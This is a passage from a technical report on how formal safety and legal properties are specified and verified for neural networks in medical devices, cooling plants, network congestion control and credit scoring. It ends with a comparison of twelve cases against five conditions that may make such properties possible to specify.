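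Both rates also leave out people without a usable result. Forty participants had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is still high enough to rule out 75%. Another 33 received no diagnosis because their images were poor, and ten of them had the disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, from January 2026, also found lower accuracy when it included patients whose images the software could not analyse.

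### What the threshold means for one patient

A sensitivity of 87% means that the software should detect the disease in about 870 of every 1,000 people who have it and resemble the trial's participants. Each person's chance of detection may be higher or lower. The expert readers' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did, so someone whose damage lies near the edge may have a much lower chance, which may be just as low at the next screening. The software detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease, but only 16 of the 19 in whom a separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

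Someone with a negative result wants to know a different probability, the chance that they have the disease anyway. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result had the disease, or about 4%. This figure depends on how common the disease is. If 5% of the people screened had it, instead of the trial's 24%, fewer than 1% of the same software's negative results would be wrong.

The definition of disease matters just as much. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity on the same patients was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The software would meet a threshold of 85% only under the first scheme.

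Even so, a regulator has to judge whether the software is better than what patients would otherwise get, and can do so with the threshold but not with a robustness proof. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Software that misses one case in eight can be a large improvement on that, although it doesn't guarantee that any particular patient's disease will be found.

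### Limits on automated insulin doses

Software that controls drug doses can harm a patient directly. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can lower their blood sugar until they lose consciousness. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it.

The FDA created a legal class for automated glycemic controllers in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ from Tandem Diabetes Care. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the requirements for the class and added them to the federal regulations as section 862.1356. The section sets no maximum insulin dose and no glucose level below which insulin must stop. It uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times, including in its requirements for clinical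 data and user training.

Its most specific requirements concern the design process. The manufacturer must trace every hazard to a measure that controls it and validate each measure in the final device. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses its connection to the sensor or pump, and operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. None of these requirements is a formula, so each manufacturer has to decide what "safe" means in a given situation and convince the FDA.

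The rule for the sensors that feed these controllers is far more exact. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires, for example, that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL lie within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value, with 95% confidence. It also contains two requirements that allow no exceptions. With $s$ for the sensor's reading and $b$ for the blood value, in mg/dL, they are

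$$s<70\;\Rightarrow\; b\le 180\qquad\text{and}\qquad s>180\;\Rightarrow\; b\ge 70$$

The second one guards against a dangerous sensor error. If the sensor reads 200 when the patient's glucose is 60, the controller will give insulin to someone who urgently needs sugar.

Both formulas have the form of a safety property, but the regulation applies them only to the results of a clinical study, so they rule out such an error only among the readings in that study. A sensor could pass and still make the same error after it goes on sale.

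Exact limits on doses exist in the products themselves. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes FDA device records, describes one in the Omnipod 5 pump. If the controller has received no glucose data for 20 minutes, the user gets no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, the steady background supply of insulin. In the notation of the earlier sections,

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{no data for 20 min}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{dose rate}\le\text{basal rate}\,]$$

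Software can enforce this rule because it depends only on a clock and a stored number, not on the patient's true glucose, which the controller can't access at that moment. The rule would therefore also permit the basal rate when that rate is too high, as it may be for someone who has just exercised. Other controllers do even less than Omnipod 5 and are easier to specify. The FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for devices that only suspend and resume insulin at specified glucose thresholds.

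None of this work made formal proof the basis for approving insulin controllers. The FDA authorised Control-IQ after a trial with 168 patients and warned at the time that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported.

These pumps are in normal use and enforce safety limits, but their algorithms do not appear to be learned. Innolitics' *DEN190034* (2019) describes Control-IQ as raising, lowering or suspending basal insulin based on measured and predicted glucose, and giving an extra dose if the prediction exceeds a predefined threshold. The description does not mention training on data. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, and the machine learning section of its record reads "N/A". The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists Control-IQ+, cleared in April, in the same legal class.

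### A network in place of an insulin controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia, where the groundwork for Control-IQ was done, have tested a learned controller on patients. They started with an experimental algorithm that uses differential equations to model how the body handles glucose and insulin, according to the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. At every step, such an algorithm predicts the effects of possible doses and picks the best one. This takes a lot of computation for a small pump, so the researchers trained a neural network to replace the algorithm, much as the ACAS Xu networks replaced a lookup table.

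Boris Kovatchev's diabetes centre ran the trial in 2023. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours on each version in a hotel (University of Virginia, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, 2024). A 2026 review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, reports that participants' glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original algorithm. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the original algorithm's computation.

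This is good evidence that the two versions behave alike in ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare failures, because the network controlled insulin for only 300 hours. Even 300 independent hours without a serious error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about one per 100 hours, and hours from the same person on the same day aren't independent.

The same group has since built a much smaller network for its next system, AIDANET. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) reports a test in which six adults wore it for a week in daily life. Their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time and below range 1.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% and 0.9% in a week with their usual devices. Six people are too few to tell whether either difference is real.

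Comparing the small network's commands with those of the original algorithm comes closer to a specification. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of the commands differed by less than 31.7 thousandths of a unit of insulin, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Someone who needs one unit per hour receives about 83 thousandths every five minutes. Differences of 31.7 thousandths would matter little if they cancelled out, but if they all went the same way, they would add up to 0.38 units per hour.

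The researchers measured this agreement afterwards on the trial's own data, so it holds for the situations that six people happened to encounter. Verifying it for all inputs would mean encoding the original algorithm as well, which is hard because that algorithm solves an optimisation problem at every step. A simpler property would avoid the comparison. With $g$ for the latest glucose reading, one could require

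$$\forall x.\;\; g(x)<70\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=0$$

so that the network never orders insulin when glucose is already low. Size should not be an obstacle. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, enough for about 3,000 weights at the usual precision, while Elbit's wildfire classifier has 92,000. Unless the network uses operations that verifiers do not support, somebody could probably settle the question quickly, but neither Pryor and colleagues nor the review mentions an attempt. AIDANET is still in trials, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists one that is enrolling patients.

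### Whether any approved device has a proved property

No manufacturer of an approved medical device seems to have published a formal property of the device's learned component. The trial report for IDx-DR contains none, and the first requirement in the FDA's rule for that device class, as reproduced by Innolitics, is for software documentation based on a hazard analysis. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) write in *Vancomycert* that the use of neural controllers in safety-critical health care "remains largely unverified". The FDA has authorised many other devices that use machine learning, and manufacturers keep most of their design documents private, so an exception may exist.

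Sirman and colleagues have proved such a property for an experimental network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic hospitals use against severe infections. Too little vancomycin fails to cure the infection and too much damages the kidneys. The researchers cite a study in which 31.7% of patients suffered kidney damage from the drug. Their clinical aim was for automated dosing never to push the drug's concentration in the blood above a toxic limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long the treatment lasts.

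### From a toxic concentration to a linear formula

This aim is a closed-loop property, so a verifier such as Marabou can't check it directly. Marabou has no model of how the body absorbs a drug, and it accepts only linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the network alone that Marabou could check and that would imply the clinical aim.

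They began with a standard equation for the concentration $t$ hours after a single dose $D$:

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

Here $k_a$ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, $k_e$ the rate at which it eliminates it, and $V$ the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises while absorption dominates and then decays. It peaks at

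$$t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}$$

which does not depend on the dose. If we insert $t^*$ into the equation, the exponentials become constants and the expression simplifies to

$$C(D,t^*)=\kappa D,\qquad \kappa=\frac1V\left(\frac{k_a}{k_e}\right)^{-k_e/(k_a-k_e)}$$

The peak is therefore proportional to the dose. If $c$ is the concentration just before a dose and $f(c)$ is the dose that the network chooses, it is enough to require

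$$\forall c\in[0,C_{\text{safe}}].\;\; c+\kappa f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}$$

All the curved mathematics is now inside the constant $\kappa$, and what remains is a linear input-output property.

For example, an invented drug might have $k_a=2$ and $k_e=1$ per hour and a volume of 50 litres. The concentration from a dose peaks after 42 minutes, and $\kappa$ is 0.01, so every 100 mg adds at most 1 mg per litre. If the limit is 20 mg per litre, the maximum dose is 2,000 mg at a current concentration of zero, 600 mg at 14 mg per litre and 0 mg at 20 mg per litre. The maximum falls in a straight line between these points, and the property requires the network's output to stay on or below that line.

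The network's inputs also include the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, so that it can estimate how ill the patient is. Marabou must prove the inequality for every combination of these values within set ranges, such as 36.5 to 40 °C for temperature and 18 to 89 years for age.

### Why one inequality covers unlimited time

If doses are at least $t^*$ apart, the clinical aim follows from this inequality by induction over doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due, and call its current value $c$. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from now on. The new dose adds at most $\kappa f(c)$, so the total never exceeds $c+\kappa f(c)$, which is at most $C_{\text{safe}}$. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the following dose is due, and the same reasoning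 applies.

The bound is cautious because it adds the new dose's peak to the full old concentration, as if the body eliminated nothing in the meantime. In the example, a 600 mg dose given when the concentration is 14 mg per litre would raise the modelled concentration to about 15, not 20.

Sirman and colleagues carried out this induction in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written by a person. A related paper with several of the same researchers, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describes the general scheme. With $\psi$ for the property of the network $N$ and $\Phi$ for the aim of the whole system, the proof has two halves:

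$$\psi(N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall f.\;\psi(f)\Rightarrow\Phi(f)$$

Marabou proves the left half for one particular network, while Rocq proves the right half for every possible dosing function, in about 1,200 lines, so only Marabou has to run again if the network is retrained. The researchers write $\psi$ once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement that Rocq can use. Using a single definition avoids a risk in earlier work, where researchers joined the two halves on paper and could have verified a slightly different property from the one the theorem needed.

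Daggitt and colleagues contrast their method with tools that follow a network and its surroundings forward in time, which rarely get beyond a few hundred steps because small overestimates accumulate. Their induction covers unlimited time, but this matters less for an antibiotic, because a few hundred steps would last for months at two doses a day if each step covered one dose. It is more useful that the induction accumulates no error and works for any positive values of $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V$ as long as $k_a\ne k_e$.

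The researchers had to change the formula slightly because the verifier, Marabou, cannot handle strict inequalities. To prove that a sum is at most the limit, a verifier searches for an input where the sum is strictly greater. The researchers therefore required the sum to be strictly less than the limit, so that Marabou would search for a sum greater than or equal to it. No network can satisfy this requirement at $c=C_{\text{safe}}$, where even a dose of zero leaves the sum equal to the limit, so they applied it only up to 99% of the limit. In the last 1%, they required the dose to be below a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, which the system treats as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two parts together imply the original property.

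With these adjustments, Marabou proved the property for a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. Rocq accepts this answer as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the result, although the rest of the argument is machine-checked.

### How far the dosing proof is from a patient

The equation describes a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals treat severe infections with vancomycin through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. This mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the approach. For an injection straight into the blood, the peak concentration is $D/V$, which is also proportional to the dose, so the same kind of linear property would work. The model also treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Sirman and colleagues note that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments, but they chose the simpler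 one to keep the proof manageable.

A harder problem is that $\kappa$ contains the patient's own absorption and elimination rates, which a doctor can only estimate. The Rocq proof covers all values, but each run of Marabou uses specific ones, such as $k_a=3.5$ and $k_e=4.5$ in the run that Daggitt and colleagues show. If the patient's real rates differ, Marabou has verified the wrong inequality. If the kidneys in the example above eliminated the drug at a tenth of the assumed rate, the same 600 mg would take the concentration from 14 to about 22 mg per litre, which is past the limit. Vancomycin can itself damage the kidneys, so the assumed rate may become wrong during treatment.

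The total in the theorem also leaves out any vancomycin already in the patient's blood at the start. The network uses this starting concentration to choose the first dose, but the total adds up only the doses given from then on. The induction should still work if the network receives the measured total every time and the earlier drug is past its peak, but the statement in the proof is slightly different.

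The ranges have a similar gap. Marabou checked white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, but many healthy adults have fewer than 7,500. A recovering patient's count may therefore fall below the verified range while treatment continues. A line of ordinary code would close this gap by replacing any reading outside the ranges with the nearest allowed value, but the proof would then depend on that code too.

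Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a hand-written rule, and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. They say its purpose was to show that a network can satisfy the property. The proof covers only overdose, so a controller that never gave vancomycin would also pass, leaving the infection untreated. A lower limit could take a similar linear form, since the amount of drug left after a fixed 12 hours is also proportional to the dose. Proving it would require an estimate that never overstates how much drug remains, but they designed their current one to overstate it.

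## Which systems in industry, computing and finance run under formal constraints?

Google's cooling controller uses neural networks that have run the cooling equipment of working data centres, within limits that ordinary software enforces. Nobody has published a proof about these networks, whereas the vancomycin network has a proved property but has not been used on patients.

### Google's data-centre cooling

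In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators applied the recommendations by hand. Two years later, the company removed the manual step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that adjusts the equipment directly in several data centres while operators supervise it. Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software selects the combination that should use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints.

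The operators define that list. Before any setting reaches the equipment, the data centre's local control system checks it again, against a list of its own. If $a_t$ is the combination of settings applied at time $t$, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the combinations that the two lists allow, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,a_t\in A_1\cap A_2\,]$$

This runtime check applies regardless of what the networks predict. The software also discards settings whose effects the networks predict with low confidence. If the controller violates a constraint anyway, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Conventional rule-based control remains available as a backup, and operators can return to it at any time.

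Gamble and Gao don't publish the constraints, so outsiders can't judge how much they rule out. They report no failures, but they don't say how often the plant had to switch to the neutral state.

Under the controller, the plant initially used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than its historical baseline, and about 30% less after nine months. This comparison can't separate the controller's effect from changes in weather or equipment. Google had restricted the controller to a narrow range of settings and expected larger savings from a wider one. The better-known figure of "up to 40%" dates from 2016, when operators still applied the settings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings reported for such systems are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another data centre would save.

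This report classifies Google's controller as having a safety property that is written as a formula and enforced outside the network. The controller was in service in 2018, but Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it is still running.

### The same method in two commercial buildings

More is known about a closely related controller called BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested with the building-equipment company Trane. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its constraints in detail. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chooses twelve settings for a plant that chills water, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. With Trane and the building managers, the researchers drew up 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. Simple examples of the two kinds, in degrees Fahrenheit,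 are

$$a_1\le 42\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(o_1,\dots,o_T)\le 45$$

where $a_1$ is the target temperature of one chiller and $o_t$ is a temperature reading $t$ steps later.

BCOOLER can guarantee the constraint on $a_1$ because software can check it before sending the setting. The constraint on the readings is a closed-loop property that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. BCOOLER therefore uses ten neural networks to predict the highest reading over the next 15 minutes. It rejects a combination of settings if the average prediction $\mu$ plus the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten predictions exceeds the limit. For example, if the average is 44.2, a combination with a standard deviation of 0.5 passes because the sum is 44.7, but BCOOLER rejects one with a standard deviation of 1.0 because the sum is 45.2.

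This margin helps when the networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues therefore promise only that the readings stay within limits if the predictions are correct. In one of the two buildings, BCOOLER met these constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller.

Early versions of the networks learned to predict the readings without taking the settings into account, because they were trained on records from the conventional controller, which had rarely varied its settings. Their predictions were accurate on past data but would have made the check useless, since it accepts either every setting or none when the prediction is the same for all of them. The researchers discovered the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then cut down the networks'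 inputs, so that the settings had more influence on the predictions, and trained on data from BCOOLER's own more varied control.

The constraints also caused problems. The building managers had never had to state their requirements so exactly, and the constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted combination of settings. When that happened, BCOOLER handed control back to the conventional system. In other cases, the constraints kept BCOOLER from taking good actions that the conventional system took, so the researchers relaxed those constraints with Trane's help.

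In another example, a 45°F limit applied to the main water sensor, which read two degrees lower than the sensor inside a chiller. BCOOLER learned that it could save energy and still satisfy the constraint by setting the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. But the constraint applied to the reading, not the actual temperature, so if the main sensor had been the inaccurate one, the water would have been too warm without any violation.

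BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy in one building and 13% in the other. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence for them is better. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the conventional controller alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was already running near its maximum.

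*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work on BCOOLER as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, so it counts as a trial. BCOOLER's 59 constraints on settings are formulas enforced around the network. The other 24 constraints are equally precise but are not guaranteed to hold. The survey does not count Google's data-centre controller as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to theirs. Whether the controller counts as reinforcement learning makes no difference to the question of constraints, because the networks are learned from data in either case and the check works the same way.

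### A cooling-tower controller at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has gone further towards verifying the neural network itself in a cooling system. Its cooling towers supply cold water to the equipment of the Large Hadron Collider, its main accelerator. Each tower has three modes: in "ventilation", a fan draws air through falling hot water; in "showering", the water falls with the fan off; and in "bypass", the water skips the spray. The controller must keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

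CERN had a conventional algorithm for this, but it needs too much memory and computation to run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that controls most industrial plants. As with the artificial pancreas, the engineers trained a network to imitate the algorithm. The network has only 32 units in four layers and computes a mode and a fan speed from three temperatures.

Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, checked six properties of a preliminary version.

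| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The network can select each mode | Inputs found |
| The fan speed can reach each of four ranges | Inputs found |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | Violated |
| If all temperatures rise, ventilation mode stays on | Violated |
| No mode receives a negative score through numerical overflow | No counterexample |
| Small input changes do not change the mode | Violated |

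The first two results are favorable because the tools found inputs showing that the network can reach every mode and speed range. Of the other four properties, only the one about overflow held, and it rules out an arithmetic error but not a bad decision.

The violated fan limit is a simple range property that requires a speed of at least 60% in ventilation mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed a counterexample in a simulator of the industrial controller and confirmed the fault was real. A line of ordinary code could enforce the limit by raising any lower speed to 60%, but it wouldn't explain why the network produced that speed.

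The robustness violation was unavoidable because a network that can select three modes must switch between them somewhere, and near that point a tiny change in temperature changes the mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use these counterexamples to map where the network switches, so that engineers can compare the switching points with what they expect.

To simplify the property about rising temperatures so they could check it, they fixed three temperatures and required ventilation mode whenever all three readings were higher, rather than comparing pairs of inputs. This turns a property of two runs into an ordinary input-output property. Elbit did much the same for its wildfire detector by computing one score in advance.

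The printed code for the six checks contains two apparent mistakes. Five of the checks state that something must *not* happen, but the one for the fan limit lacks the word "NOT". As printed, it requires the fan to be outside its permitted range, so a network that kept the fan within range would fail. Ventilation mode is also numbered 0 in that check but 2 in the one about rising temperatures. These may only be errors in the printed listing, and the simulator confirmed the fan fault separately, but a verifier running the code as printed would have checked the wrong formula without reporting an error.

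CERN's own verification tool, PLCverif, could express all six properties and worked on the code that would run on the controller. It was slow, taking 41 minutes for the fan limit alone. nnenum, a specialised neural network verifier, answered the properties it could handle in under a second, but the researchers had to split the network in two and remove its last step first. The simplest method turned out to be practical as well. With three temperatures rounded to one decimal place, within limited ranges, there are only

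$$51\times 41\times 131=273{,}921$$

possible inputs. The researchers tested all of them in 288 seconds. For a requirement on single inputs, testing every one is as conclusive as a proof, but the method quickly becomes impossible with more sensors or finer readings.

None of the six properties says that the outgoing water stays within its temperature limits, which is the controller's main purpose. That is a closed-loop property, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left such properties to future work. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from 2025, explain how one might prove them. For stability, meaning that the temperature settles near its target, engineers look for a function $V$ of the plant's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

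$$V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t)\quad\text{whenever } x_t \text{ is not the target}$$

A similar function can show that the state never leaves a safe region. A verifier can sometimes check such a condition as a property of a single step, as with the vancomycin doses. Finding a suitable function for a large network is still a research problem, and Fink and colleagues report no such proof for the cooling towers.

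Researchers have therefore checked formulas against the tower network, but it is a research prototype. *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) states that it is not deployed yet. The 2025 review lists other CERN networks for radiation monitors, steering beams and aligning crystals that intercept stray particles. Researchers have taken first steps towards verifying the radiation monitor network and are studying the robustness of the crystal alignment network. Fink and colleagues also point out that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not cover neural networks for the systems that protect a plant from accidents.

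CERN formally verifies software that protects people, but that software does not use machine learning. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how CERN engineers verified a program for the FAIR accelerator in Germany that keeps staff out of areas exposed to the beam. They found discrepancies between the program and its formal requirements, and the developers corrected them.

### Learned congestion control

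Any computer that sends data over the internet must choose how fast to send it. If it sends too fast, queues build up along the route, and packets arrive late or not at all. Most systems adjust the rate with hand-written rules. Aurora, a research controller from 2019, instead uses a small neural network that raises or lowers the rate according to recent delays and losses.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues wrote requirements for Aurora and checked them in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). One natural requirement for such a controller is that it must not stay at a low rate forever when the connection is clear:

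$$\mathbf{G}\,\text{clear}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbf{F}\,\text{rate rises}$$

This requirement, like "the drone eventually lands", is formal but not a safety property. A verifier can refute it by finding a loop, a series of situations that returns to its starting point without the rate ever rising and so could repeat forever. The researchers proved some requirements for the learned systems they studied and found scenarios that violated others.

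A counterexample shows what the network would do given a series of delays, but not whether a real connection would ever produce that series. Researchers have checked Aurora's network against formulas, but Aurora remains a research prototype. No verified learned congestion controller appears to be in production.

### Credit scores and the duty to give reasons

Lending provides the clearest case of a formal property built into neural networks in commercial use. The credit bureau Equifax sells a method called NeuroDecision, which trains networks to be monotone, meaning, for example, that more missed payments must never improve a score. This is a legal property and not strictly a safety property, because its purpose is to give people correct reasons when they are refused credit.

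US law requires such reasons. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019) quotes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which consumers must be told up to four key factors that lowered their score, in order of importance. It also quotes the Federal Reserve's statement that the equal credit opportunity regulation "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". So the law does not mention monotonicity, and Equifax arrived at it by asking which networks could supply reasons that make sense.

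Lenders commonly calculate how many points an applicant loses on each item in their credit file, compared with the best possible value of that item, and give the items with the largest losses as the reasons. In a monotone model, the best value is always at one end of the range, such as zero missed payments. In an unconstrained network, an applicant with one missed payment might score highest at three, and would then lose points for having too few.

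A lender could instead explain the network with a simpler model that approximates it. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with logistic regression. For 95% of the consumers evaluated, the simpler model gave different reasons from the network or put them in a different order. For one consumer, the network's main reason was her number of debts in collection, but the simpler model's was her use of credit cards. Paying down her cards might not have improved her actual score. McBurnett and colleagues work for Equifax, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the mismatch is a good argument for taking the reasons from the model that produces the score.

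### How Equifax makes a network monotone

Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) explains the constraint in terms of paths. An input influences the score along every chain of connections that leads from it to the output. In a network with two hidden layers, a path from input $i$ through units $j$ and $k$ has three weights, $a_{ij}$, $b_{jk}$ and $c_k$. The slope of the score with respect to the input is the sum over all such paths:

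$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j,k}a_{ij}\,b_{jk}\,c_k\;s_j\,s_k$$

Here $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the slopes of the two units' activation functions, and these slopes are never negative for ReLU and most other common activation functions. If every product $a_{ij}b_{jk}c_k$ is zero or positive, so is every term in the sum, and the score can't fall as the input rises.

In a smaller network with one hidden layer, suppose income affects the score along two paths, each through one hidden unit, and the weights along these paths multiply to 1 and −0.4. When both units are active, increasing income by 1 raises the score by 0.6 points, but for applicants whose data activate only the second unit, it lowers the score by 0.4 points. An average over all applicants could easily hide this decrease.

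Before training, Equifax reverses the sign of inputs where necessary so that the desired direction is always upwards. During training, it adds a penalty for negative paths to the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and tunes the new penalty until the network is monotone.

Once no negative path remains, the signs of the weights are enough to prove monotonicity for every possible applicant. This avoids the case-by-case search that makes other properties of neural networks require so much computation to verify. However, the condition is stricter than monotonicity. A network is also monotone if its positive paths always outweigh a negative one, but the penalty discourages such networks.

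Equifax's other documents describe a weaker check. *Optimizing Neural Networks for Risk Assessment*, a patent application (Turner and McBurnett, 2018), describes adjusting a network's size, layers or inputs until the measured rate of change has the right sign. McBurnett and colleagues test this rate for each consumer in their sample, varying each item over its full range while keeping that consumer's other data unchanged. This test could miss an applicant with an unusual file, whereas the condition on paths would cover them.

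Some items don't steadily raise or lower the risk of default. In Equifax's UK data, people who use about 10% of their credit card limit default least often. Equifax splits this item into two inputs, $\min(u,10)$ and $\max(u,10)$, where $u$ is the percentage used, and makes the score monotone in each. The score can then rise as $u$ increases to 10 and fall above that. The property is still exact, but it holds for inputs the engineers constructed, and they chose its direction from patterns in the data.

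### What the constraint costs, and where it is in use

Equifax compared constrained and unconstrained models in a trial supervised by the Bank of Spain, using three years of consumer loan data from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports that unconstrained models sometimes gave a better score for more days in default. The constrained models never did so for anyone in the data.

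The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On later data, the constrained network predicted defaults 2.0% better than logistic regression, and the unconstrained network 1.9% better. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the constraint reduced the improvement from 3.5% to 2.6%.

Equifax's own 2020 results contradict its conclusion that its constrained models "always" predict better than logistic regression. The results use the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a model better separates good borrowers from bad ones. On later data from borrowers with weak credit, an existing logistic regression scorecard reached 32.9, while the constrained networks reached 30.5 to 30.9, though Equifax cautioned that this result might be unreliable. On borrowers with good credit, the constrained network was slightly ahead, with 56.5 against 55.8.

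NeuroDecision has a formula that engineers can check against the network, and Equifax says the method is in normal use. The company announced that it had introduced NeuroDecision to customers in March 2018 and deployed it in risk models for car loans, mortgages, communications and utilities (Equifax, 2018). It doesn't publish the weights of those models, so outsiders can't check the signs of the paths. The networks that McBurnett and colleagues analysed in 2021 were research models that never went into production.

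## What made these properties possible to specify?

Equifax could write down its requirement because everyone agrees that more missed payments should not improve a credit score. Other researchers had something else to start from. For ACAS Xu it was a lookup table, and for the vancomycin network it was an equation for how the body absorbs a drug. Comparing the cases suggests five conditions that might make a formal property possible:

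- The network takes few inputs, and each has a physical unit.
- A trusted reference exists to compare the network with, such as a table, an older controller or a physical law.
- People agree on a direction in which the output should move when some quantity changes, and software can produce that change.
- Law or engineering practice has already fixed a threshold.
- Ordinary software can tell during operation that an output breaks the rule, and can replace it.

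### Twelve cases against the five conditions

The table shows whether these conditions hold for twelve cases, three of which have no published formula for what the network should output. "Yes" means the condition holds for the system, even if the published property doesn't use it. "Partly" covers cases such as RSS, which has a formula for the threshold but leaves its values to regulators.

| Case | Few inputs with units | Trusted reference | Agreed direction | Prior threshold | Software can override | Result |
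|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Formula checked |
| Elbit wildfire classifier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Formula checked |
| Collins bearing estimator | No | No | Yes | No | No | Formula checked |
| TaxiNet | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Formula tested on the whole aircraft |
| RSS following distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Formula proved for the driving rule |
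| Vancomycin network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Formula proved |
| CERN cooling tower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Formula checked |
| Google cooling | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Formula enforced |
| Equifax credit scores | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Formula checked |
| AIDANET insulin network | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No published formula |
| Pedestrian detection | No | No | No | Partly | No | Consistency rules and tests |
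| IDx-DR | No | No | No | Yes | No | Acceptance threshold |

Nine of the twelve cases have a formula, but the most common condition among them, an agreed direction, holds for only six, so none of the five conditions is necessary. Meeting all five doesn't guarantee a formula either, because AIDANET seems to meet them and nobody has published a property for it. Twelve hand-picked cases can't establish much more about any single condition, but some comparisons between them are informative.

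Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres for TaxiNet became a formula about every moment of a taxi run because a simulator can calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline at any moment. IDx-DR's 85% target remained an average over patients because nobody can write an ordinary program that calculates whether a retina is diseased. The two systems are similar in other ways. Both read photographs and had a numerical target from the start, and ordinary software cannot detect either network's errors during use.

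Software can calculate every term in the nine formulas without relying on a person's judgement. That is close to the definition of a formal specification, so it explains little by itself. It is more useful to ask where such terms come from, and the conditions contribute to them in different ways.

### What each condition contributes

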